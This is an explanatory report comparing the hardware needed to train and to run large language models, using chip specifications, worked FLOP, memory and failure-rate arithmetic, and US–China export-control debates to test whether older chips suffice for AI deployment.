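# Training and deployment compute in strategic AI competition: which hardware each stage requires

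## Two stages of computing, and the claim that they need different chips

AI companies use computing hardware to build models, which is called training, and to run the finished models, which is called inference. Training a leading model occupies some of the world's largest computing facilities for months, while a single answer from that model takes seconds. The difference matters to governments because the United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China. Several analysts argue that a country without those chips can still use AI widely, because older or weaker chips are good enough to run models that are already trained.

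### Models, tokens and the arithmetic of each stage

The models at the centre of this competition are mostly large language models, which process text as tokens. Tokens are common sequences of characters, often a word or part of one. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026). A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it uses to compute which token is likely to come next. Large models have billions or trillions of parameters.

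Training produces those numbers. In pre-training, the developer runs a huge body of text through the model, measures how far its predictions are from the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Further training follows, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software reinforces the behavior that led to success. According to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), training frontier models, the most capable of their time, takes several months of continuous work across hundreds of thousands of chips. Inference applies the parameters to new text without changing them. Deployment means inference in regular service, together with the software, networks and staff that keep it running.

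Two rules of thumb estimate how much arithmetic each stage needs, measured in FLOP (single operations on decimal numbers). Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, uses this estimate to compare models. Inference takes about 2 × N FLOP for each token the model reads or writes, because each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) uses this rule to estimate the compute needed for an automated screen for harmful conversations. Training takes three times as much arithmetic per token because the computer must also work backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, and that backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward one.

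Many current models are mixtures of experts, which divide most of their parameters into groups (the experts) and send each token through only a few of them. The amount of arithmetic per token depends only on the parameters that are active, but memory still has to hold all the model's parameters. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, activates 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, according to the model card that *Iris Content Guard* cites.

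Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Handling a 1,000-token request would take 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which is sixty billion times less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that inference typically has lower compute requirements than training. That is true when one request is compared with the whole training run, but a service that handled two billion such requests a day would use as much compute in a month as the training run.

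### What an accelerator offers

An accelerator is a processor built for this kind of arithmetic. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the US company Nvidia. Four properties of accelerators matter here. Arithmetic speed is the number of FLOP a chip can perform each second. Memory capacity determines how much of a model fits on one chip. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can read that memory, and it often limits how fast a model writes, because the chip must read the active parameters again for each new token. Interconnect is the set of links that carry data between chips when a job is too big for one. *A Growing Yard*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that moving data between chips can become a bottleneck, especially in inference, because users expect a quick reply.

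The table compares three generations of Nvidia's data-centre chips. The figures come from Nvidia's datasheets for the V100 (NVIDIA, 2019) and A100 (NVIDIA, 2021), and from its published specifications for Rubin.

| Chip | Arithmetic speed, 16-bit numbers (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Interconnect (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 32 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 80 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
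| Rubin (2026) | 4,000 | 288 | 19.2 | 3.0 |

Rubin is the frontier chip of late 2026, the newest generation on sale. Vera Rubin, the platform built around it, brought Nvidia $20 billion in its first quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Rubin is about thirteen times as fast as the A100 at arithmetic and nine times as fast at reading memory, but it has less than four times as much memory. Its arithmetic lead is wider on shorter numbers. Nvidia lists 35,000 trillion operations a second for training in its 4-bit format.

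At its full rated speed, which no chip sustains, a single A100 would need about two thirds of a second to do the arithmetic for the invented model's 1,000-token request and about 1,200 years for its training run. Training such a model therefore requires a great many chips working together. Running it is easier, and the main constraint is memory. If the model has 100 billion parameters in total, stored in 16 bits each, they take up 200 GB. That fits on one Rubin, three A100s or seven V100s, before counting the working memory that each request adds.

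### Four kinds of hardware that pass for "older"

Writers on this subject use "older", "trailing-edge" and "less advanced" for chips that have little in common.

The V100 and A100 were Nvidia's best data-centre chips in their day, but they are weaker than Rubin in every column of the table. Age alone does not confine a chip to inference, however. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, two behind Rubin, yet the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) judges it well suited to large-scale training as well as inference. Better software can also make old chips faster. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports an estimate by analysts at the research firm Alpine Macro that software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch.

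Export-reduced chips are recent designs that Nvidia weakened to stay within US rules. The main example is the H20, a variant of the Hopper-generation H100 for the Chinese market. Nvidia cut its arithmetic speed heavily but left its memory strong. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) reports that the H100 is 6.68 times as fast by Nvidia's own specifications. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists the H20 at 148 trillion FLOP/s, with 96 GB of memory and 4.0 TB/s of memory bandwidth. That is less than half the arithmetic speed of an A100 and twice its memory bandwidth. Before mass production began, the chip industry analysts Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) wrote that one of Nvidia's new chips for China would beat the H100 at language-model inference by over 20 percent. That figure has since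 been cited regularly in the policy debate as applying to the H20. The performance of a chip like this is not evidence of how a V100 would perform.

China's domestic accelerators, above all Huawei's Ascend series, are new products from a less advanced industry. RAND, a US policy research organisation, estimated in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that a training cluster might need 300,000 Ascend 910Cs to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, which are from the generation before Rubin. Software is a further handicap. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training while they can get them, though they could train on domestic ones at a higher cost. The software handicap is shrinking for inference. In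 December 2026 DeepSeek released the software it uses to serve its own models on Ascend chips, according to Chu's *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (2026).

Consumer devices, such as gaming cards, laptops and phones, are the fourth kind. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. According to the fuller text, copied on the Longterm Wiki, models that run on a gaming card sold for under $2,500 match the frontier of six to twelve months earlier. These models are small, with at most 40 billion parameters, and Epoch warns that developers may have tuned them to the benchmarks. The finding is therefore that good small models quickly follow large ones, not that last year's frontier model itself was run on a gaming card.

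### The argument in five premises

The case for deployment without frontier chips rests on five premises.

1. Training a frontier model takes the newest chips, in large numbers and with fast links between them.
2. A finished model runs acceptably on older chips.
3. Enough older chips exist to run it at a scale that matters.
4. Reliability, and integration into working organisations, do not themselves call for the newest chips.
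5. The two stages are separable, so that a state can be weak in the first and strong in the second.

If all five hold, a state that is cut off from frontier chips but has a trained model can still compete in deployment.

Jason Hsu, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, comes closest to asserting the whole argument. In *Trump’s H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race*, a March commentary in The Washington Times (2026), he distinguishes training AI models from deploying them in factories, logistics, government and the military. He writes that deployment depends more on "scale, reliability and integration" than on the best processor, and that trained models can run on less advanced hardware if it is plentiful and built into working systems. He would therefore stop blocking individual chips and focus controls on advanced training systems, very large computing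 clusters, and military, surveillance and intelligence uses. Hsu gives no measurements, so premises 2 to 4 remain assertions in his commentary.

Venkat Somala, who has worked for the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argues in *Ban the H20*, a guest post for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that inference is limited mainly by memory, particularly with long texts. By his figures, chips use only about 10 percent of their arithmetic capacity when generating tokens, against 30 to 50 percent in training. Arithmetic speed has grown about threefold every two years and memory bandwidth only 1.6-fold, so inference leaves part of a newer chip's extra arithmetic capacity unused. He estimates that a chip one generation old might give 60 to 70 percent of the current generation's inference performance, but that estimate does not apply to a gap as wide as the one between a V100 and a Rubin. On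 supply, he points to Chinese stockpiles of A100s, A800s and H800s (the last two are export-reduced versions of the A100 and H100), and to clusters that are too scattered for training but could still serve a model from many separate places.

Somala uses this to argue for tighter controls, although the argument might suggest looser ones. He accepts that older chips are useful for inference, but he thinks inference now drives progress in AI as well as its use, through models that reason at length, agents, and automated research. In his view, selling China chips that are good at inference would therefore help it innovate. His position includes premises 2 and 3 but not premise 5.

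*The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, another US think tank, makes the same objection to premise 5, that developers use inference chips to generate training data and carry out reinforcement learning. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation. If they are right, a shortage of inference chips also slows the development of new models, and a state's strengths and weaknesses do not divide neatly between training and inference.

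Premise 2 depends on what "acceptably" means. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* distinguishes whether hardware can run a model at all from whether it can do so efficiently, and notes that controls on data-centre chips could still work if the alternative is much slower. Nvidia's projections suggest a wide gap in efficiency between chip generations. The company projects that a rack of Rubin chips will train a mixture-of-experts model with a quarter as many GPUs as the previous generation, and will run one at a tenth of the cost per token. Nvidia chose the workloads, so the typical gains may be smaller, but even then they would be evidence against the idea that new chips are mainly for training.

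The usefulness of old chips does not settle premise 3 either. Alpine Macro's analysts write that for inference "chip quantity can substitute for cutting-edge quality", and cite Google's seven- to eight-year-old chips, which still run at full utilisation. This is good evidence that old chips are still useful, but it also means they are busy, so a state that wants to deploy widely cannot count on finding a large idle stock. RAND sees total capacity as a limit on the scale at which China can deploy models. Somala replies that efficient software gets more out of the hardware, so a 30-fold advantage in efficiency would more than offset a 15-fold shortage of chips. That holds only if the advantage stays in China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* doubts that China has such an advantage, and observes that most advances in one country soon reach the other.

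Premise 1 combines three requirements, any of which might hold without the others: new chips, many chips and tightly linked chips. The H200 casts some doubt on the need for the newest chips. The need for tightly linked chips looks firmer, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers it unlikely that anyone will ever train very powerful models across large numbers of home computers. Developers themselves complain about quantity. Yan Junjie, founder of the Chinese company MiniMax, said in December 2026 that limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building its M4 model, according to *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026).

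### Where the model comes from

The conclusion also requires the state to have a model to run, which none of the five premises establishes. The state can train a model, download one or steal one. If premise 1 is true, a state without frontier chips can't train its own, except to the extent that chips it bought earlier allow. A stronger case for premise 1 therefore makes the argument more dependent on models that other people trained.

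The easy way to obtain a trained model is to download one whose developer has published its parameters as open weights, which anyone can copy and run. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that the leading open models are usually much smaller than closed frontier models, so they fit on modest in-house systems and in some cases on laptops and phones. Epoch estimated that open models lag the frontier by 5 to 22 months. Somala regards the open release of an advanced American model as a transfer of technology to China whenever the model exceeds what China already has. A closed model's parameters are also files, so they could be stolen, which would remove most of the delay. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) describes how US policy in early 2025 aimed to deny China closed frontier weights as well as advanced chips.

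A copied model also goes out of date, so a state that relies on copies has to obtain a new one with each generation. China is in a better position because its companies train capable models of their own, though they still do much of that training on American hardware. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that domestic chips passed half of China's AI chip market in 2026, but Nvidia kept its lead in frontier training.

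## What training a frontier model requires of hardware

The first premise of the argument is that training a frontier model requires many of the newest chips, connected by fast links. The need for many chips follows from arithmetic. Fast links are essential between chips that share one copy of the model, but less so between copies. The newest chips save time, money and electricity, but a developer with enough older chips could in principle do the same work.

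### The arithmetic of one training run

DeepSeek's V3 model, from 2024, is a good test of the rule that training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, because the company published unusually full figures. V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. For the active parameters, the rule gives:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

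The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, or 54 days on the company's cluster of 2,048 chips. Dividing the FLOP by the chip-hours gives about 340 trillion FLOP/s per chip. The H800 is rated at about 990 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, the same as the H100, so DeepSeek achieved roughly 35 percent of the rated speed. That is within the 30 to 50 percent that Somala gives for training, so the reported hours are consistent with the rule.

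*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) made a similar check with its own formulas and predicted 2.5 million chip-hours, against the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported for all stages of training. The rule also works for a model without experts. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists Apertus-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on some 15 trillion tokens in about 6 million H200 chip-hours. Those figures imply that the chips ran at 29 percent of their rated speed.

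The next table shows V3's pre-training recomputed for older chips, assuming each chip reaches 35 percent of its rated 16-bit speed and draws its full rated power (700 watts for the H800, 400 for the A100 and 300 for the V100).

| Chip | Chip-hours (millions) | Time on 2,048 chips | Chips needed to finish in 54 days | Electricity for the chips alone (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 2.7 | 54 days | 2,048 | 1.9 |
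| A100 | 8.4 | 172 days | 6,500 | 3.4 |
| V100 | 21 | 429 days | 16,200 | 6.3 |

These figures probably overstate how well the older chips would perform. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic in an 8-bit format that neither the A100 nor the V100 supports, and it is harder to keep every chip busy in a larger cluster of slower chips. The hours also cover only the final run, not the experiments before it. Even so, 16,200 chips is about as many as Meta used for its Llama 3 model in the same year. A developer with V100s and enough time could have trained V3.

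### The largest runs of 2026

Our World in Data reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 285 times as much as V3. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified them as Grace Blackwell chips and wrote that 400,000 GPUs were "coming online next". Blackwell is the generation before Rubin.

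A Blackwell chip of this kind performs about 2,500 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s. At 35 percent of that speed, 100,000 of them would take about four months to train Astra. Matching that time would require about 800,000 A100s or two million V100s. With 100,000 chips, the run would last 2.7 years on A100s and nearly seven on V100s.

In raw arithmetic, 800,000 A100s are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the largest known data centre, shared by four companies, at about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, well above that total. The difficulty is the number of separate devices. The gap between older and newer chips also widens when developers train in shorter number formats. If a developer could train entirely in Nvidia's 4-bit format, a Rubin's lead over an A100 would grow from thirteenfold to more than a hundredfold.

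Growth in the compute used to train frontier language models appears to have come more from using more chips and training for longer than from newer chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that this compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's breakdown of the growth attributes 40 to 48 percent to the number of chips, depending on how many leading models the sample includes. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third to longer runs. That leaves about a quarter for faster chips, but this is a rough estimate because the two analyses do not use identical samples.

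About half of the notable models in Epoch's database have no compute figure, and many of these are the newest leading models. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on the sharing platform Hugging Face and found no indication of which chips were used to train more than 40 percent of them. Nvidia chips dominated among models whose training chips were disclosed, although the Chinese laboratory Zhipu AI documented training on Huawei's chips. Training runs larger than Astra's, or on older hardware than expected, could therefore be missing from these data.

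### Memory, and how developers divide the work

Training takes several times as much memory per parameter as inference. A model in 16-bit numbers needs two bytes per parameter to run, but about sixteen to train in the usual way:

- two bytes for the parameter itself;
- two for its gradient, the number that gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error;
- eight for the optimiser state, which consists of two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square, that the training software uses to set the size of each update;
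- four for a more precise copy of the parameter, because many updates are too small to register in 16 bits.

Training the hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, which a single Rubin can run, therefore takes at least six Rubins, twenty A100s or fifty V100s. The cluster must also store intermediate results from the forward pass until the backward pass uses them. Developers can save memory by discarding some of these results and recomputing them later, but this requires extra arithmetic.

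At sixteen bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 10.7 TB. DeepSeek reduced this somewhat by storing part of the optimiser state in fewer bits. A cluster of 2,048 V100s has six times that much memory, so capacity would not have ruled them out, but DeepSeek would have had to cut the model into smaller pieces, with more traffic between them.

Developers divide the work in four main ways and usually combine them. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the training text. The groups then add up their gradients so that every copy gets the same update. Tensor parallelism splits the multiplications inside one layer among several chips, which must combine their partial results at every layer before continuing. It needs the fastest links, so developers normally confine it to one server or rack. Pipeline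 parallelism places successive layers on different chips and passes intermediate results from one to the next. It moves less data than tensor parallelism, but the later chips sit idle until the first results reach them. Expert parallelism, used for mixture-of-experts models, places the experts on different chips, so each token's data must travel to the chips that hold its experts and back.

Training usually runs in lockstep. No replica can begin the next step until every replica has contributed its gradients to the current one, so the slowest chip or link determines how long each step takes. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes large Meta runs in which a step takes about 20 seconds. At that rate, a two-month run has about 260,000 steps, and a two-second delay in each step would add six days.

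In Meta's network, delay grows with distance. Messages between racks in the same zone of a building take 7 times as long as messages within a rack, messages between zones take 15 times as long, and messages between buildings take 30 times as long. Meta therefore keeps each replica, which consists of thousands of GPUs, inside one zone or building and exchanges only gradients between buildings. Training at this scale needs very fast links inside each replica but only adequate ones between replicas.

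The links between chips don't have to be the newest either. To comply with US rules, Nvidia cut the H800's chip-to-chip bandwidth to 0.4 TB/s, below the older A100's 0.6 TB/s. DeepSeek still reached 35 percent of the H800's rated arithmetic speed, after considerable work on its software.

### When one chip fails

*FFTrainer* (2025) puts a GPU's typical mean time between failures at 80,000 to 100,000 hours, or about ten years. At that rate, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs would have a GPU failure every five or six hours, not counting failures in cables, memory, disks and software.

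One chip failure can stop the whole run because the chips work in lockstep. The failed chip holds part of a replica of the model, and the rest of that replica cannot run without it. The gradient exchange cannot finish without that replica, so the other chips sit idle.

Developers limit the work lost to failures by having the training software periodically save a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and optimiser state, to storage. After a failure, software isolates the faulty machine, brings in a replacement, loads the last checkpoint on every chip and repeats the work done since. With a checkpoint every half hour, a failure loses fifteen minutes of work on average, plus the time to restart. Saving more often reduces the loss, but a checkpoint of a model the size of V3 takes up several terabytes, and writing it also takes time.

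*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that Meta's 2024 Llama 3 training run used 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Hardware caused 78 percent of the interruptions, including GPU faults (30.1 percent) and faults in high-bandwidth memory (17.2 percent). Because recovery was automated, Meta still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training.

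Salpekar and colleagues report newer figures. A recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs lost only 3 to 5 percent of its time. Memory had become the leading cause of interruptions, accounting for 22.9 percent of them, while the share caused by faults in the GPUs' arithmetic had fallen to 7.4 percent after Meta learned to isolate faulty chips.

With the same method, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs could spend as little as 44 percent of its time training, because failures came every 18 minutes and a synchronised restart took up to 10. Restarts were slower on larger clusters because setting up the connections among the chips took about 200 seconds at 98,000 GPUs, compared with 17 seconds at 16,000. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first network link failure within half an hour, even if each link failed only once in five years on average.

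Meta's remedy was to confine each GPU failure to a single replica, which goes offline while the others carry on with a little less data per step. To rejoin, the replica copies the current state from healthy GPUs and contributes a gradient of zero to its first exchange, which brings it level with the rest. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raised effective training time to 80 percent. Meta tested the effect on model quality only on 256 GPUs, and found no significant harm. Software alone nearly doubled useful output, so a developer's engineering skill can raise output as much as a new generation of chips.

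Some faults do not stop the run, and these can be harder to deal with. A defective chip may return wrong numbers without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained Gemini. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical faults to seven servers, and some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had jumped to enormous values.

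Older chips are not obviously less reliable than newer ones. *Leto* (2026) cites a production study that found 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU on H100s as on A100s, perhaps because the H100s had more than twice as much memory. An H100 is also about 3.2 times as fast, so the two chips would produce roughly the same number of memory errors for a given amount of training. But most other faults depend on the number of devices, which puts a large fleet of old chips at a serious disadvantage. At Meta's failure rate per chip, a run on 800,000 A100s would fail every two and a quarter minutes. Even Meta's improved recovery method stalls training for three minutes after each failure, so the run would hardly advance. A year-long run on 270,000 A100s would fail every six or seven minutes and lose nearly half its time to recovery. A single tightly coordinated run on that many old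 chips would need better methods than Meta has published.

### Training across distant sites

Letting groups of chips work more independently eases both the demand for fast links and the disruption from failures. Google DeepMind researchers introduced the best-known method, DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), in 2023. Each site trains its own full copy of the model for a set number of steps, often several hundred. The sites then average the changes in their parameters since the last exchange and apply the average to a shared model, from which they all start again. Exchanging data every 500 steps instead of every step cuts traffic by a factor of 500.

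For a model like DeepSeek-V3, one exchange would transfer about 1.3 TB at two bytes per parameter, which would take 18 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. That would be far too slow to do after every 20-second step, but doing it every 500 steps, or after nearly three hours of computing, would add only about 10 percent to the training time. On a home connection of 100 megabits per second, a single exchange would take 30 hours. DiLoCo thus makes it plausible to train models of this size across data centres in different cities, but not on home computers.

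Exchanging less often keeps the chips busier but can make the model worse. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) measured this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with eight participants on slow connections. At 100 megabits per second, exchanging every 100 steps kept the chips busy 36 percent of the time. Exchanging every 1,000 steps raised that to 85 percent, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 18.65 to 28.17, a large loss of quality. The paper's own method lets the chips continue computing during part of the exchange, and it reaches a given quality in much less time. Google is also still developing the approach, and *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) adapts it for training runs that can survive failures.

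The largest models trained at more than one site come from the big developers. Epoch AI lists Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 as models trained across multiple clusters, but Google and OpenAI have private networks between their sites and may not have needed a method like DiLoCo. Runs over the public internet have been far smaller. The company Prime Intellect completed an early one, INTELLECT-1, in 2024, training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Later runs may well have been larger, but Astra's training took more than 15,000 times as much compute as INTELLECT-1's.

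Low-communication training therefore reduces the need for a single large, tightly linked cluster, but it is much less help to a state whose only hardware is old and scattered. The total arithmetic stays the same or grows, because the method is somewhat less efficient. In its basic form, the method also requires each site to hold a complete copy of the model with its gradients and optimiser state. For a model of V3's size, every site would need at least 135 A100s or 336 V100s, with fast links among them.

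### The price of slower chips

Electricity is the smaller part of the cost. At their rated power, 100,000 Blackwell chips running for four months would use about 360 GWh. The equivalent A100s would use 950 GWh, and the V100s 1,800 GWh. At an assumed industrial price of eight cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost roughly $29 million, $76 million and $143 million. Cooling, servers and network equipment would raise all three figures, and the V100 figure would rise most because those chips need the most machines. A government determined to train the model could pay this. The V100s would draw about 600 megawatts, less than the largest AI data centres, which Epoch AI says are already approaching a gigawatt.

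Delay is harder to offset with money. Training runs have been getting about 40% longer each year, but Epoch AI thinks runs much longer than a year are unlikely. Chips and training methods keep improving, so a developer could often do better by waiting and starting a shorter run on better hardware than by starting a very long one now. A state with no prospect of better hardware lacks that option, but a long run still leaves it behind. Training a model of Astra's size on 100,000 A100s would take 2.7 years even without failures. With frontier compute growing fivefold a year, the leading runs would by then use about 80 times as much compute.

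No physical limit prevents training on older chips, so Premise 1 is a matter of cost and delay. The cost rises so quickly that the premise is nearly true at the frontier. A run five times the size of Astra's, which the trend implies within a year, would take four million A100s for four months, and chip failures would be frequent at that scale. Below the frontier, the premise is much weaker. A state content with the training compute of two years before Astra would need only a twenty-fifth as much as Astra used, or about 32,000 A100s for four months. Meta already runs jobs on that many chips with little lost time, and better training methods would reduce the number further. These estimates are for a run that is mostly pre-training. Reinforcement learning, in which the model generates long rollouts, makes different demands on the hardware.

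## What running a trained model requires of hardware

To run a language model, chips first process the whole prompt (prefill) and then generate the answer one token at a time (decode). Prefill depends mostly on arithmetic speed, as training does, while decode depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. Arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth across chip generations, so an older chip falls further behind in prefill than in decode. The second premise of the argument, that a finished model runs acceptably on older chips, may therefore hold for decode but not for prefill.

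### From prompt to answer

Suppose a user sends a 4,000-token document and asks for a summary. In prefill, the chips pass all 4,000 tokens through the model together, and the result at the last position gives the first token of the answer. Each layer of the model also computes two sets of numbers for every token, called keys and values, which are stored in memory as the KV cache and used when the model processes later tokens. In decode, the chips pass only the newest token through the model, add its keys and values to the cache, and use them with those of all the earlier tokens to produce the next token. They repeat this until the answer is complete.

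Without the cache, the chips would have to process the whole text again for each new token. The cost is memory. For a standard model, the size of the cache is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The factor of 2 covers keys and values, and the heads are parallel units that each compare tokens in a different way. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates the cache size for Llama 2 13B, an older model with 13 billion parameters. A text of 8,192 tokens needs 6.7 GB of cache, while the model's weights take up 26 GB. Each user needs a separate cache, so the caches for four users with texts of this length take up about as much memory as the weights.

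Prefill determines how long users wait for the first token, and decode determines how quickly the remaining tokens arrive.

### Arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth

Each token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, in prefill and decode alike. The phases differ in how much work the chip gets done each time it reads the weights from memory. Engineers estimate the time with the roofline rule:

time = the larger of (FLOP ÷ arithmetic speed) and (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth)

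The rule takes the larger figure rather than the sum because a chip can load the next numbers while still computing with the previous ones. The resulting estimate is a best case, and real systems are slower.

The table applies the rule to a hypothetical model with 30 billion parameters, all of them active, stored in 16 bits each. The weights take up 60 GB, so they fit on a single A100, H100 or H20. The A100 and H100 figures come from NVIDIA's datasheets. NVIDIA lists the H100's arithmetic speed as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, but notes that this assumes sparsity, a technique that skips some of the weights, and that the speed without it is half as high. The H20 figures come from *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes how the Chinese company Ant Group runs DeepSeek's models.

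| | A100 | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed, 16-bit numbers (trillion FLOP/s) | 312 | 989 | 148 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 2.04 | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 80 | 96 |
| Arithmetic for a 4,000-token prompt | 0.77 s | 0.24 s | 1.62 s |
| Reading all the weights once | 29 ms | 18 ms | 15 ms |
| Arithmetic for one output token | 0.19 ms | 0.06 ms | 0.41 ms |

In prefill, the chip reads the weights once for all 4,000 tokens, so arithmetic takes far longer than reading and limits the speed. In decode for a single user, the chip reads all 60 GB of weights to produce each token. On an H100, this reading takes 18 milliseconds and the arithmetic only 0.06 milliseconds.

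The H100 has 3.2 times the arithmetic speed of the A100 but only 1.6 times the memory bandwidth. By the roofline rule, an A100 runs prefill at 32 percent of the H100's speed and single-user decode at 61 percent. Somala's estimate that a chip one generation old gives 60 to 70 percent of current inference performance fits decode well but is about double the prefill figure.

### Batching

Operators make better use of the chip by batching, which means decoding for many users in the same step. One reading of the weights then produces a token for each of them. Until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, an extra user adds almost nothing to the time. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the batch size at which the two are equal:

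break-even batch = bytes per parameter × arithmetic speed ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

The batch size at which arithmetic speed replaces memory bandwidth as the limit depends only on the chip and the number format, because the number of parameters cancels out. With 16-bit weights, and ignoring the KV cache, it is 153 requests on an A100, 295 on an H100 and 37 on an H20. Batches larger than this make every user wait longer without making tokens cheaper. The same thresholds apply to the number of tokens in a prompt, so arithmetic speed limits prefill for all but very short prompts.

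A batch of 295 is hard to reach. An exercise in How To Scale Your Model uses a 30-billion-parameter model that needs 100 KB of cache per token. At that rate, 295 requests of 4,000 tokens each need 118 GB of cache, more than an H100's memory. Operators therefore split the model across several chips, which leaves more room on each for caches. They also add new requests to the batch as others finish, so places do not stay empty.

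Splitting the model also speeds up each answer, because each chip reads only its share of the weights. The gain is limited because tensor parallelism requires chips to exchange data in every layer, and these exchanges take longer as the group grows. In one of Erdil's simpler models, which includes this delay, the top speed in tokens per second grows only with about the cube root of memory bandwidth. For Llama 3 70B in 16 bits, the formula gives about 235 tokens a second on 26 H100s and about 195 on 36 A100s. These speeds are optimistic, because the formula assumes that messages between servers are as fast as messages within one. But they suggest that a group of older chips can answer a single user nearly as fast as a smaller group of newer ones.

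### Is the H20 faster than the H100?

Patel and colleagues claim that the H20 is about 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference. The Institute for Progress repeats this claim without conditions. Somala is more careful and refers to low batch sizes.

With that condition, the claim is consistent with the roofline rule. The H20 has 19 percent more bandwidth than the H100, so it should decode about 19 percent faster as long as bandwidth is the limit. The next table shows the rule's results for the 30-billion-parameter model, again ignoring the cache.

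| Requests in the batch | A100 (tokens/s) | H100 (tokens/s) | H20 (tokens/s) | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 56 | 67 | 1.19 |
| 32 | 1,090 | 1,790 | 2,130 | 1.19 |
| 44 | 1,500 | 2,460 | 2,470 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 2,170 | 3,570 | 2,470 | 0.69 |
| 128 | 4,350 | 7,150 | 2,470 | 0.35 |
| 300 | 5,200 | 16,480 | 2,470 | 0.15 |

In decoding, the H20 keeps its full lead over the H100 up to a batch of 37 requests, and the lead shrinks to nothing at 44. Above 73 requests, the older A100 is also faster than the H20. In prefill, the H20 is slower even with one request, running at less than a sixth of the H100's speed.

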